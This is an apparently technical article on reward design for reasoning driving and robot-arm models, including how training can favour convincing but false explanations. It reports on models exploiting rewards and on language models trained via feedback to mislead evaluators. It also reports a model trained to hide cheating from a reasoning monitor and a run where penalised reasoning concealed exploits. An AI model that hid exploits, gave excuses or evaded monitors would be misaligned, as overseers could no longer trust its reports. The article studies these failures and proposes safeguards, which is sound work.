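Partial credit does not help if almost every attempt scores zero. Verma suggests more SFT beforehand, easier tasks first, or a more generous score. AlphaNIST addresses the same problem for robot arms by starting from a nearly finished assembly. A gate can also check something simpler than success. In *Towards Long-Lived Robots* (2026), a robot's action output is rewarded for matching the demonstrated action only if it first passes a format check.

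### Weights and scales

In GRPO, a reward's effect depends on how much it varies within a group. Alpamayo-R1's judge scores from 0 to 5 and its agreement reward is 0 or 1, so in an unweighted sum a one-point difference in the judge's score would count as much as the whole agreement reward. Squared distances in metres can be far larger than either of these rewards. NVIDIA's description of the reward lists the three components but not their weights.

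A rare penalty can have a surprisingly large effect on the rollouts that avoid it. Foutter and colleagues use a formatting term that gives +1 for well-formed output and −10 for malformed output. If one rollout in a group of 16 is malformed, this term gives each of the other 15 an advantage of about +0.69 before any rescaling, even if it drives at a pedestrian.

Lowering the weight of an easy reward may not stop it from dominating. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The models took about 100 steps to learn to be brief, and their accuracy dropped at first. Cutting the length reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a seven-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit, but cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

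The team then gave the length reward only for correct answers. With their own training method, accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With ordinary GRPO, accuracy rose on some benchmarks and fell on others. If writing a convincing reason is easier than driving well, giving the reason's reward a low weight may likewise be a weaker safeguard than giving it only when the vehicle drives well.

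GDPO, the method the paper is named after, normalises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together, which removes differences in units. On a task that involved calling software tools, a small model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy across five runs, compared with 30.2% under GRPO. But GDPO does not solve B's problem. It gives the four rollouts at the crossing +2.58, −0.61, −0.88 and −1.09 before a final rescaling that leaves the signs unchanged.

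Verma tried four versions of a similar method, and none beat the gated reward. Verma attributes this to correlation between the rewards, since an agent that searches well also tends to ground its answers well. Two of the four results are weaker evidence against the method, because one version was unstable and another ran out of memory.

Liu and colleagues also tested GRPO without dividing by the spread of the rewards, which is how Alpamayo-R1 computes its advantages. On the tool-calling task, the model trained this way never learned the required format. The result does not apply directly to Alpamayo-R1, which did learn to write reasons and paths in order, but it is a reason to track every reward separately.

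### A second recipe: VLA-World

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving*, present a model called VLA-World with a different division of rewards. The model describes the scene, predicts its own position half a second ahead and generates an image of what the camera would then show. It writes its reasoning about that image, chooses an action, and plans a path for three seconds. The reward is a weighted sum of five parts:

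$$R = \lambda_{\text{fmt}}R_{\text{fmt}} + \lambda_{\text{pred}}R_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_{\text{vis}}R_{\text{vis}} + \lambda_{\text{act}}R_{\text{act}} + \lambda_{\text{traj}}R_{\text{traj}}$$

- $R_{\text{fmt}}$ checks that each kind of output is inside the right tags.
- $R_{\text{pred}}$ scores the half-second prediction and its consistency with the final path.
- $R_{\text{vis}}$ checks that the generated image has the right number of valid tokens.
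- $R_{\text{act}}$ compares the chosen action with the correct one.
- $R_{\text{traj}}$ scores the accuracy and smoothness of the final path.

The paper does not give the weights for combining the rewards. No part of the reward assesses the content of the reasoning, so "slowing for the cyclist" gets the same reward on an empty road as on a busy one, if it is in the right place. This removes the incentive to write reasons that impress a judge, but it also means that training can correct a false reason only through its effect on the other outputs.

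The team removed the rewards one at a time and measured the average path error on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives:

| Training | Average error |
|---|---|
| All five rewards | 0.30 m |
| Without $R_{\text{pred}}$ | 0.41 m |
| Without $R_{\text{vis}}$ | 0.42 m |
| Without $R_{\text{act}}$ | 0.62 m |
| Without $R_{\text{traj}}$ | 0.72 m |
| No reinforcement learning | 0.71 m |

Without the trajectory reward, the other four rewards combined did no better than no reinforcement learning at all. This fits the lesson from Alpamayo-R1 that movement needs its own reward. A version without the reasoning step had an error of 0.85 metres, so the text appears to help the driving even though nobody graded its content. Wang and colleagues do not report whether the reasons were true or matched the path.

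The reasoning is supposed to let the model revise its first guess, but $R_{\text{pred}}$ rewards a final path that stays close to that guess. The conflict is probably mild, because $R_{\text{pred}}$ covers only half a second. In that time, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared instead of holding a constant speed falls only about 0.6 metres short of its predicted position.

Reinforcement learning for robot arms has mostly used simpler rewards. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) combines a reward for completing the task with one for correctly formatted reasoning, and *VLA-Thinker* adds a small reward for correct formatting to its reward for success. Neither paper's reward depends on the content of the reasons.

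### How strongly to favour the best rollout

Where standard GRPO pushes down rollouts with negative advantages, the objective printed in *Alpamayo-R1* gives every rollout a positive weight:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\beta A_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta A_j}}$$

Training then raises the log-probability of every rollout in proportion to its weight. The parameter $\beta$ sets how sharply the weights favour the best rollout. If all the weights are equal, the updates cancel on average, so a rollout becomes more likely only if its weight is above the equal share, which is 25% for four rollouts.

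With the gated advantages from the crossing and $\beta = 1$, the weights are 61% for A, 22% for B and 8% each for C and D. B gets slightly less than an equal share of 25%, even though its advantage is positive. With $\beta = 3$, A gets 95% and B 5%. A high $\beta$ can therefore undo the protection that the gate gave to correct braking with poor text. It also makes training more sensitive to the judge's errors, because one wrongly inflated score can give a sample nearly all the weight.

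### The penalty for drift

Both recipes subtract a penalty when the policy moves away from the SFT model. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ. If training fully maximised the average reward minus $\lambda$ times this divergence, the resulting policy would be

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\lambda}$$

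where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the SFT model and $\tau$ is a rollout. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a rollout that scores 0.1 more than another becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to it as it was at the start. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the factor is about 22,000. The same coefficient can therefore be strict or almost meaningless, depending on the scale of the reward.

VLA-World penalizes the policy for drifting from the SFT model, with a coefficient of 0.01. Wang and colleagues write that this penalty prevents reward hacking, but it can only limit it. If a judge overrates a phrase that the SFT model already uses often, the policy can use the phrase even more often without drifting far.

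A strong penalty also preserves the SFT model's faults. If that model usually drives on at the crossing, the policy has to move away from it to learn to brake, which the penalty discourages. Developers could use a weaker penalty for the trajectory than for the text. They could also update the reference model during training, but Verma warns that this ties the policy less closely to the original model.

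### Choosing the training scenes

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation because every update needs new rollouts and new scores, so NVIDIA's team used only some of its scenes. To choose them, it converted the rewards of each scene's rollouts into probabilities with the same exponential formula and compared these with the model's own probabilities. A large difference meant that the model gave high probabilities to rollouts with low rewards, so the scene got high priority. This would happen if the model gave C a probability of 70% and the rewards implied 8%. The team mixed these scenes with a similar number of random ones to keep the data varied.

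This measure can also pick scenes that provide no training signal. If all four rollouts fail the gate and get the same reward, the rewards imply a probability of 25% for each. The model's probabilities may be very uneven, so the measure would show a strong disagreement even though every advantage is zero. A developer who uses a gate should therefore check that the rewards within the group differ.

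The order of the scenes may also matter. *SimHack* (2026) compared eight orderings of programming tasks and found that the order changed how soon a model began to exploit its reward. A simulation run beforehand predicted the ranking with a correlation of 0.79. The effect might differ for driving scenes, but developers can try more than one order on a small model first.

### Separate credit for text and movement

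The log-probability of a rollout has two parts:

$$\log \pi(\tau) = \log \pi(\text{reason} \mid o) + \log \pi(\text{trajectory} \mid o, \text{reason})$$

Ordinary GRPO applies the same advantage to the text and the action. *DeepThinkVLA* does this for its robot arm, using one value for every token in an attempt. Under the gated reward, sharing the advantage reinforces B's clumsy text along with its braking, and makes C's accurate sentence about the pedestrian less likely because the car drove on.

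The number of tokens in each kind of output matters too. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) found that actions made up less than 16% of the tokens its language agents generated, so when every token got equal credit, most of the credit went to the reasoning. It therefore shifts weight towards the action tokens. The imbalance is greater for the robot arm of Zawalski and colleagues, which uses 7 action tokens out of about 350. Alpamayo-R1 has the opposite balance during reinforcement learning, with 128 tokens for a trajectory and about 40 for a typical reason. VLA-World also generates an image, and its tokens dominate the updates, according to Wang and colleagues.

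Two other methods for language agents separate the credit completely. *TRCA* (2026) applies its advantage only to the tokens of the executed action and leaves the reasoning tokens out. *MCPDisCo* (2026) computes one advantage from the reasoning rewards and another from the action rewards, and applies each only to its own tokens. At the crossing, that would give:

| | Credit to the text | Credit to the movement |
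|---|---|---|
| A | +0.35 | +0.5 |
| B | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| C | +0.35 | −0.5 |
| D | −0.45 | −0.5 |

Training now reinforces B's braking and discourages its text, which a single advantage could not do. But C's text gets as much reward as A's, so the gate no longer protects the text from a judge that rewards convincing writing. Whether that is acceptable depends on the text's purpose, because C's sentence correctly describes what matters on the road but is false as an announcement of what the car is about to do. *MCPDisCo* also notes that the two abilities remain connected, because the action still depends on the preceding text and both use the same parameters.

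Another drawback of separate credit is that a sentence that helps the car brake gets no credit for it, which matters when the reasons are meant to improve the driving. One solution is to estimate the sentence's contribution by sampling. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes VinePPO, which does this for mathematical reasoning by generating several continuations from the same point and averaging their rewards. A driving model could keep the written reason fixed and sample several trajectories after it. If three quarters of the trajectories after "slow down for the pedestrian" stop in time, compared with half of all trajectories, the sentence's credit would be the difference, +0.25.

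This would require several extra trajectories for every reason, and according to the survey, such an estimate is not automatically a causal effect. It would still suit the problem well, because a sentence that had no influence on the path would tend to receive no reward. The evidence for all these methods comes from language models, so their benefit for vehicles and robot arms is still a guess.

### Curves to watch during training

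The total reward is the least informative curve. In *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), two training runs for language agents had overlapping reward curves, while their entropy separated from about step 20 and stayed apart. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Developers should therefore plot each reward separately, along with measurements on held-out scenes that play no part in the reward:

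| What the curves do | What it probably means |
|---|---|
| Reasoning score rises, agreement falls | The text is improving without the movement, as in Alpamayo-R1 with the reasoning reward alone |
| Agreement rises, close encounters do not fall | Text and movement match, but the behaviour is still unsafe |
| Agreement rises, "slow down" becomes rarer in scenes where the expert slowed | The policy is changing its words to fit its movement |
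| Total reward rises, held-out driving gets worse | The policy is collecting the easier rewards |
| Rewards within a group become identical, with a low mean | Every attempt fails, and a gate may be blocking all learning |
| Rewards within a group become identical, with a high mean | The scenes have become too easy |
| Entropy falls towards zero | The policy is settling on stock reasons or a single manoeuvre |
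| Drift from the SFT model rises, held-out results do not improve | The policy is changing in ways that only the reward measures |
| Reasons get longer, their accuracy does not improve | The judge or the way the loss averages over tokens favours length |

Verma found that warning signs such as falling entropy usually appeared 30 to 100 steps before the reward broke down, and suggests intervening if entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. That threshold comes from language models, so a model that outputs trajectory tokens needs its own, preferably one for the text and one for the movement. With a single threshold, varied driving could hide that every reason has become the same.

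Measures of behaviour can also give earlier warning than the reward. In some of Verma's runs, the number of searches per question jumped about 15 steps before the reward fell. The closest equivalent for a vehicle is the mix of manoeuvres it declares and carries out. If that mix shifts suddenly on a fixed set of scenes, the developer can save a checkpoint at once and compare a sample of the new reasons with their trajectories. If the reasons no longer match the trajectories, the developer can restart training from an earlier checkpoint with a different reward.

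## How training comes to favour convincing reasons

A reward with a heavy collision penalty can still improve a policy's writing faster than its driving, because the text score separates good rollouts from bad ones far more often than the penalty does.

Suppose a car hits something in 1 of every 200 rollouts, and training samples a group of eight rollouts per scene. If collisions are independent, about 96% of groups contain none. Every rollout in those groups has the same collision score, so raising the penalty from 10 to 100 has no effect on them. The text scores still differ, so GRPO reinforces the reasons that the judge rates highest. Real collisions cluster in difficult scenes, which leaves even more groups without one. A movement score that varies in every group, such as distance from the expert's path, reduces the imbalance between text and movement but does not measure danger.

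The judge also has better information about the words than about the movement. A still image doesn't show how hard a gripper is squeezing a glass, or that a car passed 20 centimetres from a cyclist between two frames. People who judge from video can be misled too, as they were by the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp a ball.

Words are also easier to change. One phrase can raise the judge's score in every scene, while good braking depends on the speed, the distance and the road. Suppose each training step multiplies the probability of a rollout by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\eta$ is a small step size, and then rescales. If a feature appears in a share $p$ of rollouts, its share changes by about

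$$\Delta p \approx \eta\,p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}})$$

where the last bracket is the difference in average reward between rollouts with and without the feature. Compare two features:

- **A specific-sounding detail in the text.** It appears in 20% of reasons and adds 0.1 to the reward, whether or not it is true. Each scene raises its share by 0.016η.
- **Braking in time for a half-hidden pedestrian.** The policy manages it half the time, and it adds 1 to the reward. Each scene that calls for it raises its share by 0.25η, but only 1 scene in 100 does.

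Over 100 scenes, the detail gains 1.6η and the braking 0.25η. These totals assume that learning in one scene carries over to the others, which is more likely for a turn of phrase than for a manoeuvre. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so developers may soon be able to replace invented numbers like these with measured ones.

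### Three ways for text and action to come apart

The same pressure can produce three different faults, and no single check catches all of them.

| Outcome | Vehicle | Robot arm | What catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good text beside a bad action | Writes "slowing for the pedestrian" and drives on | Writes "setting the cup down gently" and drops it | Movement and agreement scores |
| Good action explained by a false cause | Stops for a pedestrian and writes "slowing for the cyclist" | Grips a bottle low and writes "the cap is loose" when it is tight | Checking the text against the scene |
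| Bad action excused | Drives on and writes "maintaining speed because a van is close behind" | Breaks a cup, replaces it and writes "the old cup was dirty" | Movement score |

Rewarding only the text is likely to produce good reasons alongside bad actions. NVIDIA's run with only the reasoning reward moved in this direction, since the reasons improved but agreed less with the path.

A model can learn to give false reasons for good actions even when the movement reward works perfectly, because rewarding a safe drive also reinforces whatever the model wrote during it.

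Excuses are the hardest to detect from the text. The van may be close behind, and the car does maintain its speed, so the sentence is grounded and agrees with the movement. A judge without a reference could also accept the reason it gives. Adding an agreement reward makes excuses more likely, because a policy that keeps driving can earn that reward by justifying what it does. The broken cup example comes from *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021), a survey that discusses whether robots should be allowed to give untrue explanations. It involves no training, but a reward for satisfying explanations could produce the same sentence.

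### Evidence from language models

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest experiment on convincing but wrong output. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings or on automated predictions of those ratings. It distinguishes three quantities that developers often treat as one: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and the score used in training.

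One model in the study answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. Both had about seven billion parameters. The question-answering model was trained with two versions of a reward model that imitated human judgements. The programming model was rewarded when its programs passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests.

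Then 45 people evaluated outputs from before and after training without being told which was which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, which they could run. They earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
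| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The approval rates for wrong outputs cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase cannot come from the model failing different problems. Careless evaluation cannot explain it either, since the evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tested them slightly more.

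After training, when the question-answering model defended a wrong answer, it invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less often. Incorrect programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their errors misled people far less often.

The programming result matters most for robots because the reward scored only behaviour, not explanations. It used too few tests, and the policy learned to pass those tests. A movement reward that checks only collisions and lane boundaries could fail in the same way.

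Later work turned to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) draw on experiments from the same year by Baker and colleagues. In those experiments, models that exploited flaws in their rewards often stated their intention in phrases such as "Let's hack", so a monitor that read the reasoning could catch more of these exploits than one that checked only the actions. Citing the same work, Korbak and colleagues also warn that training the reasoning directly may make it reflect the model's decisions less faithfully.

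In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) deliberately created an extreme case by training a seven-billion-parameter model to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. The model often failed hidden tests, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of its cheating solutions.

Google produced a milder case by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe the company's approach to safety for that model. The measurements are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also fell on the written reasoning. Over the course of training:

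- words associated with exploiting the reward became 61% less frequent;
- features of the solutions associated with exploiting it became 26% more common;
- the share of exploits that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of exploits, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46, while the openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked the vocabulary would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, open discussion of exploits stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, although the result comes from a single small run.

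*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is encouraging, but a lower rate of cheating does not show that the models give accurate accounts of the cases where they still cheat.

### What carries over to vehicles and robots

The same selection process applies to robots and vehicles, because it depends only on how rewards change probabilities. If a judge overrates a kind of sentence, training makes that kind of sentence more common, whether the policy's other output is a program or a steering angle. In both settings, a policy penalised for an honest statement can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by leaving the statement out.

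The size of the effect may not carry over to vehicles and robots. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had to judge an argument or a program under time pressure. A car's movement leaves a physical record, from which software can measure how close the car came to a pedestrian without relying on the car's explanation. Developers who use such records therefore have a better defence against being misled than the evaluators had.

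A driving model's reasoning also differs from a language model's. Korbak and colleagues give two grounds for expecting a language model's reasoning to be informative. On hard tasks, the model needs the text as working memory, because long chains of computation have to pass through it. On easier tasks, the model may have a habit of writing down what it is doing, which they consider less robust than need. A driving model has little need for such a memory, since some planners drive well without writing anything, so its trace depends mostly on a habit learned from reference reasons.

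A trace of about 40 tokens also leaves little room for a statement like "Let's hack". A driving policy that exploits its reward is more likely to write an ordinary sentence such as "keep lane, road clear". The equivalent of Google's measurement would be to track, throughout training, the share of near misses and failed grasps whose text does not mention the hazard. NVIDIA's comparison of rewards and Foutter and colleagues' tests come close, but neither includes that figure.

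### Whether to grade the trace at all

Korbak and colleagues argue for leaving the reasoning ungraded. A developer who scores only the final output does not directly train the reasoning to look good, so the reasoning may contain things that would be penalised in the output. The system can then give a passenger or operator a separate explanation, which the developer can grade for clarity and politeness.

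They also warn that showing the reasoning to users could create pressure to make it "look safe". If a car read its trace aloud, for example, the manufacturer would not want passengers to hear "may not stop in time". This is the best argument for giving passengers an explanation separate from the trace.

In *Alpamayo-R1*, the trace is a short statement of a decision and its causes, meant to guide the trajectory. So the argument for grading the trace is that an error in it is an error in the plan, and needs correcting as much as a faulty sensor does. Supporters of grading can add that imitation alone often produces wrong reasons.

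The evidence on accuracy favours grading the reasons. When Foutter and colleagues rewarded their planner for its trajectory alone, only about half of its scene descriptions matched the image. In their comparison of two Alpamayo versions, reinforcement learning reduced the forward error by similar amounts whether or not the reasons were grounded, as long as the two versions gave similar reasons. Improving the movement evidently does little to make the text more accurate.

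While Alpamayo-R1's action expert learns to produce trajectories, a block stops its corrections from reaching the language model, so the text never adapts to help the expert produce better ones. Ungraded reasoning in a language model still has to help produce a good answer, but this trace has a weaker connection to the car's final movement.

It is less certain that traces guide the action. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* reports that changing the meaning of the reasoning moved the trajectories of four driving models much less than blanking the cameras did. If the text barely affects the path, correcting the text improves the description more than the plan. Grading the text may still be worthwhile if it is displayed to passengers, but it can't be justified as a way to fix the driving.

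Korbak and colleagues accept that training the reasoning directly could make models reason more safely, and that a large gain in safety could justify a small loss of information.

Anwar and colleagues propose another option, which is to reward a trace for how much it reveals about the output, without a judge. For each prompt, the method samples several pairs of a trace and an output. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability of output $i$ after trace $k$, and let $\bar p_i$ be the average of that probability over all the sampled traces. Pair $i$ then gets the reward

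$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{\bar p_i}$$

where $L_i$ is the length of the output in tokens. The reward is high if the output is much more probable after its own trace than after the other traces for the same prompt. Suppose a car's output is the single token "brake", and its probability after the four sampled traces is 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. A trace that made braking likely earns log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. If braking had a probability of 0.9 after all four traces, the reward would be zero, because the text would reveal nothing.

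The method caps the highest rewards so that training concentrates on the least informative traces. It also penalises changes to the outputs that follow a given trace, which discourages the model from developing a private code. The reward applies only to the trace tokens and the penalty only to the output tokens.

Anwar and colleagues applied this to the model that had learned to hide its cheating:

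| Version | Cheating solutions caught | Honest solutions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Without the penalty on changed outputs | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for longer reasoning instead | 3.9% | – |

The full method also produced the most solutions that actually worked. The length reward led to reasoning about as long as the full method's, so length explains little of the gain. However, the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating. The model can also improve its score either by revealing what it was already doing or by changing what it does, and the reward does not distinguish between the two.

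As with the likelihood-based rewards described earlier, text that names a vehicle's action can score well under this reward even if it gives a false cause. The reward may also provide little useful signal when the planner's path hardly depends on the text. All the rewards would then be close to zero, and because the method rescales them within each group, tiny accidental differences could produce advantages as large as those from real differences.

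On balance, developers lose less by grading a driving model's trace than a language model's, because an ungraded driving trace is often inaccurate anyway. But the grade should cover only facts that someone can check against the scene, not how reassuring the text is. If engineers need the trace to find faults, a separate explainer that shares no parameters with the driving model should write the passenger's version. Korbak and colleagues point out that pressure on one kind of text can spread to another through shared parameters.

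### What explanations do to people's trust

Convincing reasons matter partly because passengers and operators may not reliably discount them. Studies suggest that people notice obvious errors, but that an explanation also changes their opinion of the machine's behaviour.

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people simulated drives with spoken and written explanations. Each drive had three versions in which the car moved identically. In one, the explanation was accurate, such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road". Another gave the right action but the wrong cause, a cyclist. In the last, both were wrong. Participants rated each version from 0 to 10, apart from a yes-or-no choice about relying on the car, which the researchers rescaled:

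| Average rating | Accurate | Wrong cause | Wrong action and cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Preference for relying on it | 3.65 | 2.43 | 1.60 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in its driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

False explanations therefore lowered trust. The last row also shows that a false explanation can lower people's rating of good driving even when the driving is unchanged. A convincing explanation may likewise raise the rating of poor driving, although the study did not test that. The study also had no version without an explanation, so it can't show whether accurate explanations raise trust above the level for a car that gives none.

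The errors were unusually easy to spot because participants could see the pedestrian and watched the same drive with different explanations. Kaufman and colleagues cite other research in which non-experts tended to miss false explanations and believe the system. They also cite evidence that it is hard to create trust through explanations when a system performs badly.

Some robot studies find that people have poor reasons for trusting explanations. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020), users trusted longer explanations of the robot's route, even after being told that a shorter one covered everything important. The paper suggests that the longer explanations only appeared to offer more support.

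Explanations can also repair trust. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot that declined to help immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount with or without an explanation, but recovered better over time when the robot gave one. In *REX* (2024), people trusted a robot more when it repaired a problem and explained what it had done than when it did nothing, but that comparison cannot separate the effects of the explanation and the repair. *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (2021) found lower trust after a failed collaboration and cites earlier work in which explanations prevented such a drop.

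Explanations are not harmful in themselves. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes a robot that surveyed locations for threats. One version had a faulty camera and could not detect threats that required vision. Better explanations from that version were associated with better decisions by the people working with it. Those explanations reported the robot's confidence or its sensor readings, which gave people something to check. A robot trained to give explanations that satisfy a judge might offer only reassurance.

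The most worrying case is a poor action paired with a plausible but false explanation that the passenger cannot check. These studies do not test this case directly. Until someone does, developers should not treat passengers' trust as evidence that either the driving or the reasons are good.

### Safeguards

The scorer, whether a person or a program, should score the behaviour before reading the explanation. Kaufman and colleagues' results show how an explanation can affect a person's rating of the driving, and experts can be swayed too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an example from tests of Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic language model. When peralice skimmed the attempts that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, the model's account was so persuasive that the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the numbers in the account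 differed from those in the code, and that the grader had been right. peralice calls the post tentative, but its lesson is easy to apply. The scorer should record the distance to the pedestrian or the position of the gripper first, and should not revise that score after reading the reason.

Good text should never make up for a safety failure, and gating the text reward on safety can ensure this. But under a strict gate, every explanation of a failure gets the same reward, so an honest warning earns no more than an excuse.

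The reward should not make honesty about an error more expensive than silence. Suppose a car is too close to a crossing to stop. If late braking costs 0.5 and writing "too close to stop" costs another 0.3, the policy gains 0.3 by leaving the warning out. Google's accidental penalty created this kind of incentive. One solution is to give the movement a score of 1 or 0 and add a small bonus for accurate text:

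| Movement | Text | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stops in time | Accurate reason | 1.2 |
| Stops in time | False reason | 1.0 |
| Does not stop in time | "Too close to stop, braking hard" | 0.2 |
| Does not stop in time | "Pedestrian waiting, maintain speed" (false) | 0 |

The honest warning now gets a higher reward than the excuse, but every safe stop gets a far higher reward than either. The bonus must stay small, or the policy could increase its reward by getting into unsafe situations and admitting it. If every rollout in a group fails, the bonus is the only difference between their rewards, so training should apply it only to the text tokens. Otherwise, training would also reinforce the movement that came with the warning.

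Developers should also audit rollouts where the text and movement scores diverge. If the two scores were unrelated, about 100 in 10,000 rollouts would be in both the top tenth for text and the bottom tenth for movement. If that number rises to 300 during training, the judge is giving high marks to text that accompanies some of the worst driving. People should compare the text in those cases with the vehicle's log.

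That audit misses cases where the machine acts well but gives a false cause, because both scores can be high. To find these cases, developers need to check the stated causes in a random sample of successful rollouts against the machine's logs.

Any automatic detector needs testing on text from the current policy as well as on planted errors. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It detected flawed programs almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained the model to write them, but did little better than chance when the model had learned to mislead through ordinary feedback. Foutter and colleagues' critic, Pinocchio, learned partly from planted errors, and its other examples all predated reinforcement learning. A developer who uses such a critic should keep adding reasons from later in training to its examples, labelled by people who have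 first scored the movement.

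## Testing whether the reasons drive the movement

A developer can use a vehicle's log to confirm that a stated reason is true and matches the movement, but not that the movement depended on it. To test for that, the developer has to change something and run the model again. The easiest change is to cut the text short. More demanding tests involve replacing the text, changing the scene, or asking what would have happened if the scene had been different.

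### Cutting the reasoning short

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, measured how much a robot arm's action changes when the arm has to act before it has finished reasoning. Their arm writes $N$ reasoning steps, such as a plan, a sub-task and a list of visible objects, and then produces an action $A$. For each $i$ from 0 to $N$, they stopped the text after step $i$, made the model act at once, and compared that action, $A_i$, with the original:

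$$\text{AF}_i = \lVert A_i - A\rVert_1$$

This score, which Duan and colleagues call action faithfulness, is the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers that make up the two actions. A high score means the action depended on the missing steps, while a score near zero means it was already settled without them.

*Fast ECoT* is mainly about speed. Its method reuses text from one moment to the next, since about 92% of a typical plan stays the same. Duan and colleagues used the score to check whether this shortcut weakened the link between text and action, and over 1,000 steps of simulated tasks, it mostly did not. But the score was notably low when the arm wrote no reasoning, which means the arm did nearly the same thing without any text. They suggest this is because their model started from OpenVLA, which acts without reasoning.

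That result also casts some doubt on the score. Removing all of the text removes more information than removing half, so a measure of the content's influence should usually be highest when all of the text is gone. A half-finished trace may disturb the action simply because it is an unfamiliar input, much as Mendi and Bent found with a language model.

Higher faithfulness scores also did not go with better performance. The fastest version of the arm acted on slightly outdated reasoning and generally scored lower, yet it completed 77.5% of its tasks, compared with 70.3% for the original.

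Cutting the text short is still a useful first test. If the action stays the same, it did not depend on the rest of the text. If the action changes, the developer needs another test to separate the effect of the text's content from that of its format.

### Replacing the trace

Replacing the text keeps the format and changes the content. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* applies six edits to the reasons that four driving models write:

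| Edit | What replaces "slow down for the pedestrian at the crossing" |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Reduce speed for the person crossing" |
| Filler | Meaningless punctuation of the same length |
| Deletion | Nothing |
| Negation | A fixed sentence saying that the path is clear and the car should keep its speed |
| Rewrite | A language model's version with a different decision |
| Swap | A decision from another scene |

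The paraphrase is the control. If $D$ is the distance between two paths, the effect of an edit $T$ is

$$\Delta_T = D(a_T,\ a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_{\text{para}},\ a_{\text{self}})$$

where $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path that follows the model's own reason. Suppose an opposite decision moves the path by 40 centimetres and a paraphrase moves it by 38. The change in meaning then accounts for only 2 centimetres. One language model writes the edits, and another from a different family checks that the decision really changed.

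An average can hide a strong effect in a few scenes. AutoVLA's net response to a swapped decision averaged 1.2 centimetres, which could mean 1.2 centimetres in every scene, or 1.2 metres in one scene out of 100 and none in the rest. Developers should also count the scenes in which the car chose a different manoeuvre. A model passes if an opposite decision usually changes the manoeuvre in the stated direction and a paraphrase does not. It fails if both edits have about the same effect.

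The clearest pass comes from a robot arm. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* tests DeepThinkVLA on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks that share one scene. A program swaps the names of objects, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". The model writes a new trace every ten simulation steps, and the researchers intervened each time. Each row covers 600 attempts:

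| Instruction | Trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Wrong | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

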